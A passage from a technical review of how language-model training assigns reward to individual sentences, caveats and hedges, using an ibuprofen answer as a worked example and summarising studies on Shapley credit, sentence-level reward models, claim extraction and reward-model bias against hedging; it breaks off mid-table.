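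Records of ordinary use can even make a helpful warning look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, includes a proof that the same text, actions and outcomes may fit both a helpful effect and an equally large harmful one when something unrecorded influences the action. For example, if a model mostly warns people who mention stomach trouble, and the records omit that detail, the warned users may suffer more bleeding than the unwarned ones even if the warning helps.

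### Dividing an answer's value among its sentences

A developer who knows what every version of an answer is worth still has to decide how much reward each sentence gets. Suppose the dose sentence alone is worth 1.0, after subtracting the effort of reading it and the harm it may cause. The ulcer warning alone is worth −0.1, because someone who receives no dose and takes no tablets has nothing to be protected from. Together they are worth 1.9.

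A scorer can turn these three values into credit for each sentence in several ways. It can judge each sentence alone. It can apply a deletion test, which credits a sentence with the difference between the answer's score with it and without it. It can use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which averages what a sentence adds over all possible orders of adding the sentences. Or it can score the answer as it grows and credit each sentence with the change in the running score.

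| Method | Dose | Warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence alone | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Deletion test | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Running score, dose first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Running score, warning first | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

The methods differ in how they treat the 1.0 units of protection that exist only when both sentences are present. Judging each sentence alone credits this protection to neither. The deletion test credits all of it to each, because removing either sentence destroys it, so the credits add up to 2.9 for an answer worth 1.9. The Shapley value splits it equally, since the warning follows the dose in half of the possible orders. Adding unrelated sentences to the answer would not change this split. If the warning needed two other sentences to be useful, it would get only a third of the protection they provide together.

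The right choice depends on whether the training algorithm adds up the credits. PPO does, so the total matters. Adding the warning raises the total Shapley credit from 1.0 to 1.9, and this increase of 0.9 is the warning's actual value. The total deletion credit rises from 1.0 to 2.9, an increase of 1.9, which is 1.0 too much. This excess credit encourages too many warnings. For example, a warning that prevents 0.06 units of harm but adds 0.1 units of reading burden makes the answer worse, yet adding it raises the total deletion credit by 0.02.

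When an algorithm updates each sentence using only that sentence's own credit, the deletion test gives the right incentive because it measures how much the answer gains from the warning. The Shapley value, however, can discourage a useful warning. Suppose a warning prevents 0.15 units of harm and reading it imposes a burden of 0.1, for a net value of +0.05. Its Shapley value is the average of −0.1 and +0.05, which is −0.025. With that reading burden, a warning must prevent more than 0.2 units of harm to have a positive Shapley value, twice the 0.1 at which it becomes worth including.

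The deletion test can fail when a warning is repeated. Suppose the answer gives the ulcer warning twice in slightly different words. The second copy only adds reading time, so the answer is worth 1.8. Removing either copy raises the value to 1.9, so each copy scores −0.1 and neither gets any credit for protection. Training that acts on both scores at once could remove both copies, leaving an answer worth 1.0.

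Shapley values err in the other direction by giving each copy about +0.07, which mildly encourages the repetition. The running score works best here. If the dose comes before both copies, the first copy gets 0.9 and the second gets −0.1. A developer who prefers the deletion test can remove all sentences with the same message together, which gives the pair a joint credit of 0.8.

### Deletion tests and Shapley values in training

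Recent work has used both ideas to train language models, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) used a deletion test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It replaced parts of the model's working with a placeholder, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct final answer fell. Parts that caused a larger fall got more weight in training, from 0.5 to 4.

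Three small models gained between 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points over the standard method, which weights every token equally. Only one gain was statistically significant at the end of training, but reversing the weights made all three models do worse than the standard method, which suggests that the test was measuring something real. For 3.5% of the parts, removal made the correct answer more likely.

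In this form, the test would miss the value of the ulcer warning, because removing the warning hardly changes the probability that the model goes on to write "no more than six tablets in 24 hours". Khandoga and colleagues expected the method to work less well where correctness does not depend on a single answer. A deletion test for caveats has to measure the expected benefit to readers instead.

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the missing sentence. The tester can leave the rest of the answer unchanged, as in the table, or have the model rewrite the answer from just before the warning. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the second approach on reasoning problems. The model identifies the step where it likely went wrong, returns to it and generates several new continuations. This beat both standard training and restarts from random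 steps.

For a warning, the two approaches measure different things. Suppose that when the model is restarted, it adds the warning later half the time. The new endings are then worth 1.45 on average, and the original warning gets a credit of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The lower figure measures how much giving the warning at that point mattered, since the model might have given it later anyway. As the model gets more reliable at adding the warning, this credit shrinks towards zero, even though readers need the warning as much as before. Zhang therefore recommends that researchers always report what replaced the removed part and how the text continued. The survey also treats the verdicts of judges and reward models as stand-ins for credit until someone has checked them against such comparisons.

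An exact calculation of Shapley values needs a score for every possible subset of sentences, which means 32 scores for the five-sentence ibuprofen answer and more than a million for an answer of 20 sentences. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the calculation practical by grouping neighbouring pieces of text, so that the number of scores grows only with the square of the number of pieces. It uses an ordinary reward model, replaces missing pieces with blank spaces, and can work on tokens, phrases or whole sentences.

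A language model judge preferred the resulting summaries to those from standard RLHF 61.2% of the time, and the resulting answers to general instructions 56.3% of the time. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies the same principle to sharing a reward among several candidate answers.

These results show that Shapley credit can help a model learn from a reward, but it cannot correct the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the best possible policy stays the same, because the credits for a finished answer add up to its original score. If the reward model scores the answer lower with the ulcer warning than without it, the policy will learn to drop the warning, perhaps faster than it would without Shapley credit.

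In one of their examples, a qualification loses credit in this way. They rewarded a model for writing positive film reviews, and it wrote that some scenes were at first "disturbing to sit through" but that the story was powerful and moving. The Shapley method gave the quoted phrase negative credit. That was correct for a reward based on positive sentiment, but someone deciding whether to watch the film might find that phrase the most useful part of the review.

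### Scoring the answer as it grows

Running scores are much cheaper than Shapley values, because they need only one score after each sentence. The credit for sentence $j$ is

$$r_j = v(s_1,\dots,s_j) - v(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})$$

where $v$ is the score of the answer so far. In the sum of these credits, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the score of the complete answer and the score of an empty one. The total therefore depends on the order of the sentences only if the score of the complete answer does.

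Wu and colleagues used such a reward in a separate experiment on toxic language. They gave GPT-2 large, an early language model, sentence openings known to provoke toxic continuations and had it generate up to 48 tokens. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the text from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's score before that sentence was added minus its score afterward.

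For each opening, the researchers recorded the most toxic of four continuations. They also measured perplexity as a rough guide to fluency. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

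Sentence rewards produced less toxic and more fluent text than a single reward did, and toxicity fell faster during training. Apart from a constant, both kinds of reward have the same total for any given text, so the main difference is when the model receives them. Wu and colleagues also tuned each version separately, setting the drift penalty at 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. The weaker penalty may explain part of the lower toxicity.

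Toxicity suits this method well because a detector can score any text, and a sentence is often toxic regardless of what surrounds it. But the value of a warning depends on other sentences, so its credit changes with its position. In the example, the warning gets 0.9 if it follows the dose and −0.1 if it comes first. The total is 1.9 in both cases, so an algorithm that adds up all rewards with equal weight doesn't favor either order.

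That changes if the algorithm discounts later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per sentence, giving the dose first earns $1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.81$, while giving the warning first earns $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 2.0 = 1.70$. Discounting therefore favours putting warnings late, where a reader who stops after the dose will miss them.

Developers can avoid this by not discounting, which Cao and colleagues describe as the usual choice for text. Alternatively, they can credit each sentence with 0.9 times the new score, minus the old score. Both orders then earn 1.54.

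A warning's value also depends on how unfinished answers are scored. The calculations above score the text as if it ended there. Nikulkov instead trained reward models to predict the final score, given how the answer is likely to continue. With such a model, an answer that opens with the ulcer warning gets a high score immediately if the dose is almost certain to follow, so the warning gets almost as much credit when it comes first as when it comes after the dose.

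But this kind of prediction can also leave a reliable warning with very little credit. Suppose the model adds the ulcer warning 90% of the time after giving the dose. The predicted score after the dose is $0.9 \times 1.9 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 1.81$. Adding the warning then raises the score by only 0.09, while ending the answer without it lowers the score by 0.81. The incentive to include the warning is still 0.9, but most of it is now a penalty for leaving the warning out. Anyone who looked only at the credit each sentence in the answer received might conclude that the warning hardly mattered.

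### Sentence scores learned from whole-answer preferences

Labelling individual sentences is expensive, so some researchers have trained reward models to work out sentence scores from preferences between whole answers. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* starts from the change in the running score at each sentence. The method learns a weight for each sentence and trains the weighted sum of these changes to predict which answer people preferred. Without the weights, the intermediate scores would cancel in the sum and leave an ordinary whole-answer score.

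The weights are meant to be higher where the text so far is closer in meaning to the complete answer. If training achieves this, closing sentences will tend to get large weights, so the sign of a closing warning's score would matter more.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, this model beat a whole-answer reward model by an average of 2.7%, with its biggest advantage in reasoning. A judge also preferred a language model trained on sentence scores to one trained on whole-answer scores 58.5% of the time. After a correction for answer length, the figure fell to 51.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the improvement.

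Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, divided answers into segments, starting a new one wherever the language model was especially uncertain about the next token. They trained the average segment score to predict people's preferences and compared the results with other units of reward. The win rates below are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge answers to 805 instructions.

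| Unit of reward | Win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 1,940 |
| Segment, scored by the whole-answer reward model | 14.4% | 691 |

Scoring segments also worked better than scoring whole answers with two other starting models. Scoring sentences and clauses worked slightly worse than scoring whole answers and produced the longest text, so finer feedback does not always help. In the last row, the researchers used an ordinary reward model to score segments without retraining it. The language model ended up worse than before training, and its answers shrank by more than half. The shorter answers probably lost caveats along with other material, though nobody counted the caveats.

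*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* reports a similar failure. A language model trained on sentence scores from an ordinary reward model lost 76.5% of comparisons with one trained on purpose-built sentence scores. Cao and colleagues, however, got good results from ordinary reward models using Shapley values, perhaps because a Shapley value averages over many incomplete versions of an answer, while a running score compares only two.

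Benchmark gains of this kind do not show that a reward model values warnings correctly. The sentence scores are learned from the same preferences as before, so they reflect the same oversights. If the model adds up its sentence scores, raters who choose for themselves will again teach it a score of −0.06 for the ulcer warning. Scoring by sentence identifies the warning as the cause of the lower preference but does not correct the penalty. The opposite error is just as possible, since raters who like answers that sound careful will teach the model a positive score for "I am an AI, not a doctor".

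Adjusting the scores before training can turn a warning's small positive score into a negative one. Yin and colleagues subtracted the average score for segments at the same position in an answer, so a warning that scored below that average would count against the answer. Without any such adjustment, however, their win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%.

A developer can deal with the blind spot in the preference data by adding pairs of answers that differ only in a warning and labelling them according to the warning's calculated value. If one unit of benefit equals one point of reward, a value of +0.9 means the answer with the ulcer warning should win $\sigma(0.9)$, or 71%, of comparisons, instead of the 48.6% it would win if raters chose for themselves.

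## Splitting answers and labelling the caveats in them

Before labelling or scoring a caveat, a developer has to decide where it begins and ends. The usual units are the sub-sentence, the sentence, the free span (any stretch of text an annotator chooses to mark) and the extracted claim, which a language model writes out as a separate statement. Splitting an answer into the wrong units can make a sound caveat false or meaningless before anyone scores it.

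| Unit | The ulcer warning | "Ibuprofen may ease back pain only slightly" |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-sentence | Splits into the people at risk, the bleeding and the danger | Stays whole |
| Sentence | Stays whole | Stays whole, with one label for the doubt and the finding |
| Free span | Depends on what the annotator marks | An annotator may mark "may" alone |
| Extracted claim | Can lose the people at risk | Can become "Ibuprofen eases back pain" |

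### Cutting up the text

Wu and colleagues cut sentences at commas and semicolons. In the ulcer warning, this leaves "if you take blood thinners or have ever had a stomach ulcer" with no mention of the hazard, and "ibuprofen is more likely to make your stomach bleed" with no mention of who is at risk. An annotator who sees the whole sentence will still understand it, but has to label each piece separately and may well decide that "which can be dangerous" is unnecessary. The cuts also depend on word order. "Ibuprofen is more likely to make your stomach bleed if you take blood thinners" is a single piece, but moving the condition to the front adds a comma, which splits the sentence in two.

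One advantage of splitting an answer into pieces smaller than a sentence is that annotators can score a safety limit separately from the dose. They can then credit "no more than six tablets in 24 hours" for protecting the reader, whereas a label on the whole sentence gives the dose and the limit a single score.

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) splits answers into sentences because longer segments bring back the coarseness of whole-answer scores and shorter ones are hard to assess. GPT-4 scored every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each quality. Splitting by sentence keeps the ulcer warning whole, but the scheme treats a sentence's helpfulness, correctness and safety as independent of the other sentences. A judge that follows this principle will rate the dose sentence equally safe with or without the ulcer warning,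 so the warning gets no credit for making the dose safer.

The method also uses low-scoring sentences unevenly. When two answers differ in length, it trains on the same number of sentences from each, taking the highest-scoring ones from the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring ones from the rejected answer. Suppose the ulcer warning has the fourth-highest score in a five-sentence answer, and the other answer has three sentences. Training ignores the warning if people preferred the longer answer, but uses it as an example of what to avoid if they rejected that answer.

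Scoring by sentence brought modest gains. With one starting model, the method's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary DPO. With another, it was 32.1%, compared with 31.7%. Scoring all five qualities instead of helpfulness alone added less than half a point. The benchmark tests general instruction-following, so these figures are weak evidence of how the method affects caveats.

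A sentence can also be too small a unit. Suppose the answer had read, "Some people should ask a pharmacist first. This includes anyone who takes blood thinners." Read separately, the first sentence looks like stock advice and the second gives no advice. Annotators need to see the whole answer and be able to join neighbouring sentences into one unit.

Free spans let annotators mark exactly the words that matter, but two annotators rarely choose the same ones, so Wu and colleagues moved to fixed units. Text2Grad (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written criticism instead. It matches each phrase of the criticism to words in the answer and turns the matches into rewards. If a critic of the ibuprofen answer wrote that "the safety advice is generic", Text2Grad would have to match this to the line about not being a doctor, because matching it to the ulcer warning would penalise the wrong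 sentence.

### Claims that lose their conditions

Extracting claims is a technique from fact-checking. In the approach that FActScore made popular, one model breaks each sentence into short claims and another checks whether each claim is true. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examined what this approach does to medical answers.

One of their examples is a referral telling a patient to expect a possible visit to a specialist if the tests are unusual. FActScore's method split it into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they may recommend a specialist. The condition became two assertions, and the referral no longer depends on it. The same method would split the ulcer warning into "You take blood thinners", "You have had a stomach ulcer" and "Ibuprofen is more likely to make your stomach bleed". The first two are false for most readers, and the third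 now applies to everyone.

Two annotators checked every claim that the method extracted from three chatbot answers. They judged 14 of the 75 claims valid and found that 17 had lost a condition or qualification. Huang and colleagues' own method, which uses instructions and examples they wrote for medical text, produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid and 4 were incomplete. These rates are rough because they come from only three answers.

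*VERISCORE* (2024) loses caveats in a different way, by extracting only verifiable claims and ignoring advice. It extracted only ten claims from the three answers, none of them incomplete. It extracted nothing from 44 of 300 chatbot answers based on doctors' replies. It would probably skip "Take them with food", which is advice, along with most referrals. A reward based on the extracted claims would then give those sentences no credit.

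Even Huang and colleagues' medical method can separate a warning from its hazard. A Yahoo! Answers user replied to a question about losing weight quickly by mentioning laxatives and adding "however do not recommend". The method kept the claim that people mention laxatives as a way to lose weight, but dropped the advice against using them. FActScore's method kept "The recommendation is not being made" but not what the writer was advising against, and *VERISCORE* extracted no claims.

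These choices can change a score substantially. When GPT-4o checked the claims from the 300 chatbot answers against its own knowledge, it accepted 32% of the claims from FActScore's method, 70% from Huang and colleagues' method and 82% from *VERISCORE*. The 82% figure leaves out answers that yielded no claims. A developer who used such a score as a reward could raise it by 50 points by switching from FActScore's method to *VERISCORE*, without changing the answers.

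### Keeping a hedge with its claim

One remedy is to forbid paraphrase. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires the model to copy claims exactly as written, even if they seem wrong. That should keep "may" and "only slightly" in the sentence about back pain. But the prompt also limits claims to four per sentence or ten in total, whichever is lower, so an answer of twenty sentences can yield only ten claims. If the model extracts claims in order, it may hit the limit before it reaches a warning at the end.

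Another remedy is to store the hedge as a number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a prompt to extract each assertion and give it a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. The score is how likely the assertion is to be true, judging only by the answer's wording. "Ibuprofen may ease back pain" might become "Ibuprofen eases back pain" with a score of 0.6. A developer can then check the claim and, separately, whether that much doubt is justified. Answers that avoid the question need separate handling because they get an empty assertion and a score of 1.0 under this prompt.

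Annotators can also record the hedging words themselves, as in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), which also labels how confident the speaker sounds and how precise any quantities are. One of its examples marks "up to" as a hedge in a sentence about a grant of up to 4,000 shekels. In the ibuprofen answer, "up to" is part of a safety limit ("up to three times a day"). If a developer marked hedges from a word list and then penalised them, the model could avoid the penalty by dropping the limit. Annotators therefore also have to record what the words do in the sentence.

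A developer can test extracted claims before using them, whatever method produced them. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes checking whether each claim follows from the original text, whether the claims together cover its content, and whether any missing context would change the verdict on a claim. "Ibuprofen eases back pain" fails the first check because it does not follow from a sentence that contains "may". "Ibuprofen may ease back pain" passes the first check even though it omits "only slightly", so the coverage check is needed to detect the omission.

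The sentence is the safest default unit for labelling most caveats, provided that annotators see the whole answer and can join sentences that depend on each other. Extracted claims are useful for checking facts, but each one should stay linked to its original sentence so that a label on one claim is not mistaken for a label on the whole warning.

### A label for good caveats

Splitting an answer into good units doesn't help if nobody labels the caveat as useful. CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators labels for useful caveats, but their study shows why such labels may not be enough.

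The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered each question twice. In a pilot, three annotators marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then marked passages and ticked reasons, producing a dataset of 277 answers.

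Three of the reasons for liking a passage describe caveats: it "assesses how reliable the info is", it "flags an important caveat or potential pitfall", or it "acknowledges a limitation or the uncertainty involved". The reasons for disliking a passage include that it is unnecessary, too wordy, or "feels generic or incomplete". A reader who has had an ulcer could like the ulcer warning for flagging a pitfall, while a reader who has not could call it unnecessary. Annotators were told to imagine they had asked the question themselves, so they had little reason to think about readers at greater risk. They could also put both a like and a dislike on the same words, for example when a warning was useful but badly written.

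Annotators marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The dataset has only 145 liked passages, so the caveat labels cannot have covered many. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report how often annotators ticked each reason, but they plan to release the data, which would allow a count.

The marked passages were also long, averaging roughly 79 words (about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages). That is longer than the whole five-sentence ibuprofen answer. An annotator could easily have marked a passage that contained a useful caveat because they disliked something else in it.

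The original model then received all of an annotator's marks and reasons but rewrote only the disliked passages. Pairing each rewrite with the version before it gave 1,303 training pairs. If the model left a liked caveat alone, the caveat appeared in both versions of every pair, so no pair compared an answer with the caveat to one without it. However, the prompt had no instruction to preserve liked passages, and it allowed changes to the surrounding text.

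What happens to a disliked caveat probably depends on why the annotator disliked it. If an annotator marks "I am an AI, not a doctor" as generic, the model might replace it with something better, such as advice on when to see a doctor. If an annotator marks the ulcer warning as unnecessary, the model is likely to remove it, and training then teaches the policy to prefer the answer without it.

The method clearly improved answers in general. People compared the trained models' answers on 40 new questions, and an automated judge compared answers on 138 questions. The comparisons were expressed as Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters.

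| Training data | Rating by people | Rating by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fully rewritten answers, as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary preference pairs means people would be expected to prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 263 human comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 81%. The small lead over full rewrites was not statistically significant. Nobody counted caveats before and after training, so it is unclear from the ratings whether the better answers kept them.

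To give the caveat labels a direct effect, a developer could delete each liked caveat and train the model to prefer the original answer to the shortened one. The reasons annotators choose from would also need to change, because CH-Wang and colleagues wrote theirs for answers based on a retrieved document and expect feedback on advice or therapy to look quite different. Their reasons for disliking a passage don't include sounding too certain or leaving out a danger. Annotators also need a question about the answer as a whole, because they can't highlight a missing warning.

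### Getting annotators to agree

Annotators agreed much more in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which asked them a narrower question, than in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where they had almost no agreement on exact passages and reasons. The *Pushback* annotators marked phrases that a model used to correct or endorse a user's false statement, including hedged corrections such as "possibly an oversimplification". The researchers began with seven categories, practised on shared examples, and merged or dropped the categories that people could not reliably tell apart, which left four. On English answers, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 overall and 0.80 for hedged corrections.

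The newer study had an advantage in this comparison, because its English annotators had trained together at length and a model had preselected lines likely to contain such phrases. Still, many disagreements during development arose because one annotator had missed a phrase, which they accepted once the other pointed it out. This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' view that annotators often leave a passage unmarked simply because they overlooked it.

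The researchers left out categories that required technical knowledge, such as explanations of why a statement was wrong, because annotators could not recognise them reliably. Drug warnings also require technical knowledge, so a clinician or pharmacist should supply the facts about risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled the rest of the data, agreed less with the two English annotators on hedged corrections (kappa 0.69 and 0.66) than on explicit ones (0.86 and 0.79). A developer who uses a model to label hedges should check more of its work than its overall agreement suggests.

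### A labelling procedure

The procedure below asks about a sentence's purpose, and it works for any sentence, whether or not it looks like a caveat. Labellers see the whole conversation and answer these questions on behalf of everyone likely to read the reply:

1. What hazard or doubt does this sentence address, and which other sentence does it bear on?
2. Which readers does it concern?
3. What would those readers do differently if it were missing?
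4. Does another sentence in the answer already tell them this?

For the ibuprofen answer, with nothing known about the user, the labels might look like this:

| Sentence | Hazard or doubt | Readers | Effect of removing it | Said elsewhere? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose | Taking too much | Every adult who takes it | Some would take too many tablets or take them too often | No | Requested information, with a protective limit |
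| 2. Food | An upset stomach | Anyone taking the dose | Some would take it on an empty stomach | No | Protective, minor |
| 3. Back pain | Whether the drug will help much | Anyone taking it for back pain | Some would keep taking it for longer | No | Hedge and finding, both useful |
| 4. Ulcers | Serious bleeding | People who take blood thinners or have had an ulcer | Some would take it without checking whether it is safe for them | No | Protective, serious |
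| 5. "I am an AI, not a doctor" | Too much trust in the source | Anyone who takes the reply for a clinician's advice | Hardly anyone would act differently | No | Little or no protective value |

The third question also exposes a weakness in the ulcer warning, which names a danger but not what to do about it. A labeller should be able to mark a sentence as "keep, but improve", because a plain dislike could lead to its removal. Adding "ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it" would make the warning more useful.

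Labellers will probably overestimate how much a hedge changes what people do. In an experiment with responses from *Pushback in a Haystack*, English-speaking participants judged a false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after a hedged correction and 46.7% after an explicit one. For serious hazards, the wording is worth testing on readers instead of relying on a labeller's guess.

If an answer gives the same warning twice, labellers should mark only the less useful copy as a repeat, because marking both, as a deletion test can, may cause training to remove both. Identifying boilerplate requires comparing answers to different questions, because no one can recognise it from a single answer.

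After labelling the individual sentences, labellers should say whether the answer leaves out any serious hazard. A second labeller can then accept or reject each of the first one's marks and add any that are missing, which separates real disagreements from oversights. Because seeing the first labeller's marks could sway the second, two people should label a sample of answers independently.

Storing the answers to the questions is also better than storing a single verdict of good or bad. If the user later mentions taking warfarin, only the answers about readers and the effect of removing the caveat need to change. A developer who decides that minor hazards deserve less reward can adjust the weights without having the sentences relabelled.

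## Testing whether the scorer penalises hedges

A scorer can penalise caveats even when the developer has labelled them carefully, because reward models and judges learn from all their training data, and the developer's labels may be a small part of it. A paired test can detect this. The tester adds a hedge to an answer, changes nothing else, and has the scorer rate both versions. Both versions make the same claim, so any difference in score comes from the hedge or from the extra words.

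### The order a fair scorer should produce

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compare four versions of each answer. For a question about the capital of Australia, they would be:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct ($C$) | The answer is Canberra. |
| Correct but hedged ($C+U$) | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. |
| Wrong but hedged ($I+U$) | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. |
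| Wrong and direct ($I$) | The answer is Sydney. |

A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should score them in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A needless hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but that answer should still score higher than any wrong one. Of the two wrong answers, the hedged one does less damage because it gives the reader a reason to check.

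An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) supports that last step. Twenty-five people saw the openings of an AI's replies to hard questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer. After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. After a plain opening such as "The answer is", they relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when the opening expressed certainty. Readers therefore take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

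The four-step order suits only questions with a settled answer. The evidence that ibuprofen helps back pain is thin, so "ibuprofen may ease back pain" is more accurate than "ibuprofen eases back pain" and should score higher. A tester who applied the order to that claim would reward overconfidence.

### Results for five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa model. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and the percentages below are simple averages over those sets. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one. The last column shows how far accuracy fell when the correct answer had a hedge.

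| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

On average, all five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points and left three of the models doing worse than guessing, so a policy trained on their scores would often get a higher reward for a direct wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

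The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. When Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 98% of the time. When it ranked them wrongly, it still did so 94% of the time. If the penalty had reflected the model's accuracy, it would have been much weaker when the ranking was wrong.

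### Removing the hedge from the score

Fein and colleagues also found a cheap repair that does not require retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the final activations for a set of hedged answers, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that points from plain answers to hedged ones. For any new answer with activations $h$, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

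$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the model computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h$, the repair changes the score by $-(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. When hedging lowers the score, $w \cdot p$ is negative, so the answers furthest along the hedging direction $p$ gain the most. After the repair, two answers that differ only along $p$ have the same score.

The repair nearly eliminated the penalty. Hedging a correct answer now changed accuracy by −1.8 to +3.6 points. Hedged wrong answers beat direct wrong ones 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. When the models ranked the plain answers correctly, they still preferred the direct version of the correct answer 59% to 72% of the time, in line with the required order.

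The repair barely changed general accuracy on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The four newer models moved by 0.6 points or less, while DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. In the 257 comparisons where the repair changed which answer a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty the answers expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for the ones they replaced. A direction learned from one stock phrase therefore also affected ordinary answers, though the shift was small.

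Removing a direction also removes any useful information that lies along it. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a confidence label (low, medium or high) to each answer and removed the directions for the three labels. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label the model preferred and whether it could pick the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half of each direction avoided the loss.

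The most likely side effect for caveats is that the repair also raises the scores of boilerplate disclaimers. The model's activations for "I am an AI, not a doctor" may well be close to those for "I'm not entirely sure", since both phrases play down the speaker's authority. This is a guess, but a developer can check it by scoring disclaimers before and after the repair.

### The cost of extra words

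"I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words to a four-word answer, so some of the penalty could come from length. Fein and colleagues tested length separately, using correct solutions to school mathematics problems that averaged 171 words and padded versions that averaged 477. Padding made all four newer reward models less likely to prefer the correct solution to a wrong one. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the three Skywork models lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this training can overcorrect.

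An added warning may not always lose points, because the same four models tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those correlations mix answers to different questions, and the longer answers may simply be better. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of an extra sentence on the kind of answer they care about.

Language models used as judges also react to words that add nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. A test for hedges or warnings therefore needs a control sentence of the same length.

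### Language models as judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early benchmark of how judges handle hedges. In its main task, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. GPT-4o had inserted common hedges into the candidates, and people had checked that the results read naturally. These are the shares of correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted:

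| Judge | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
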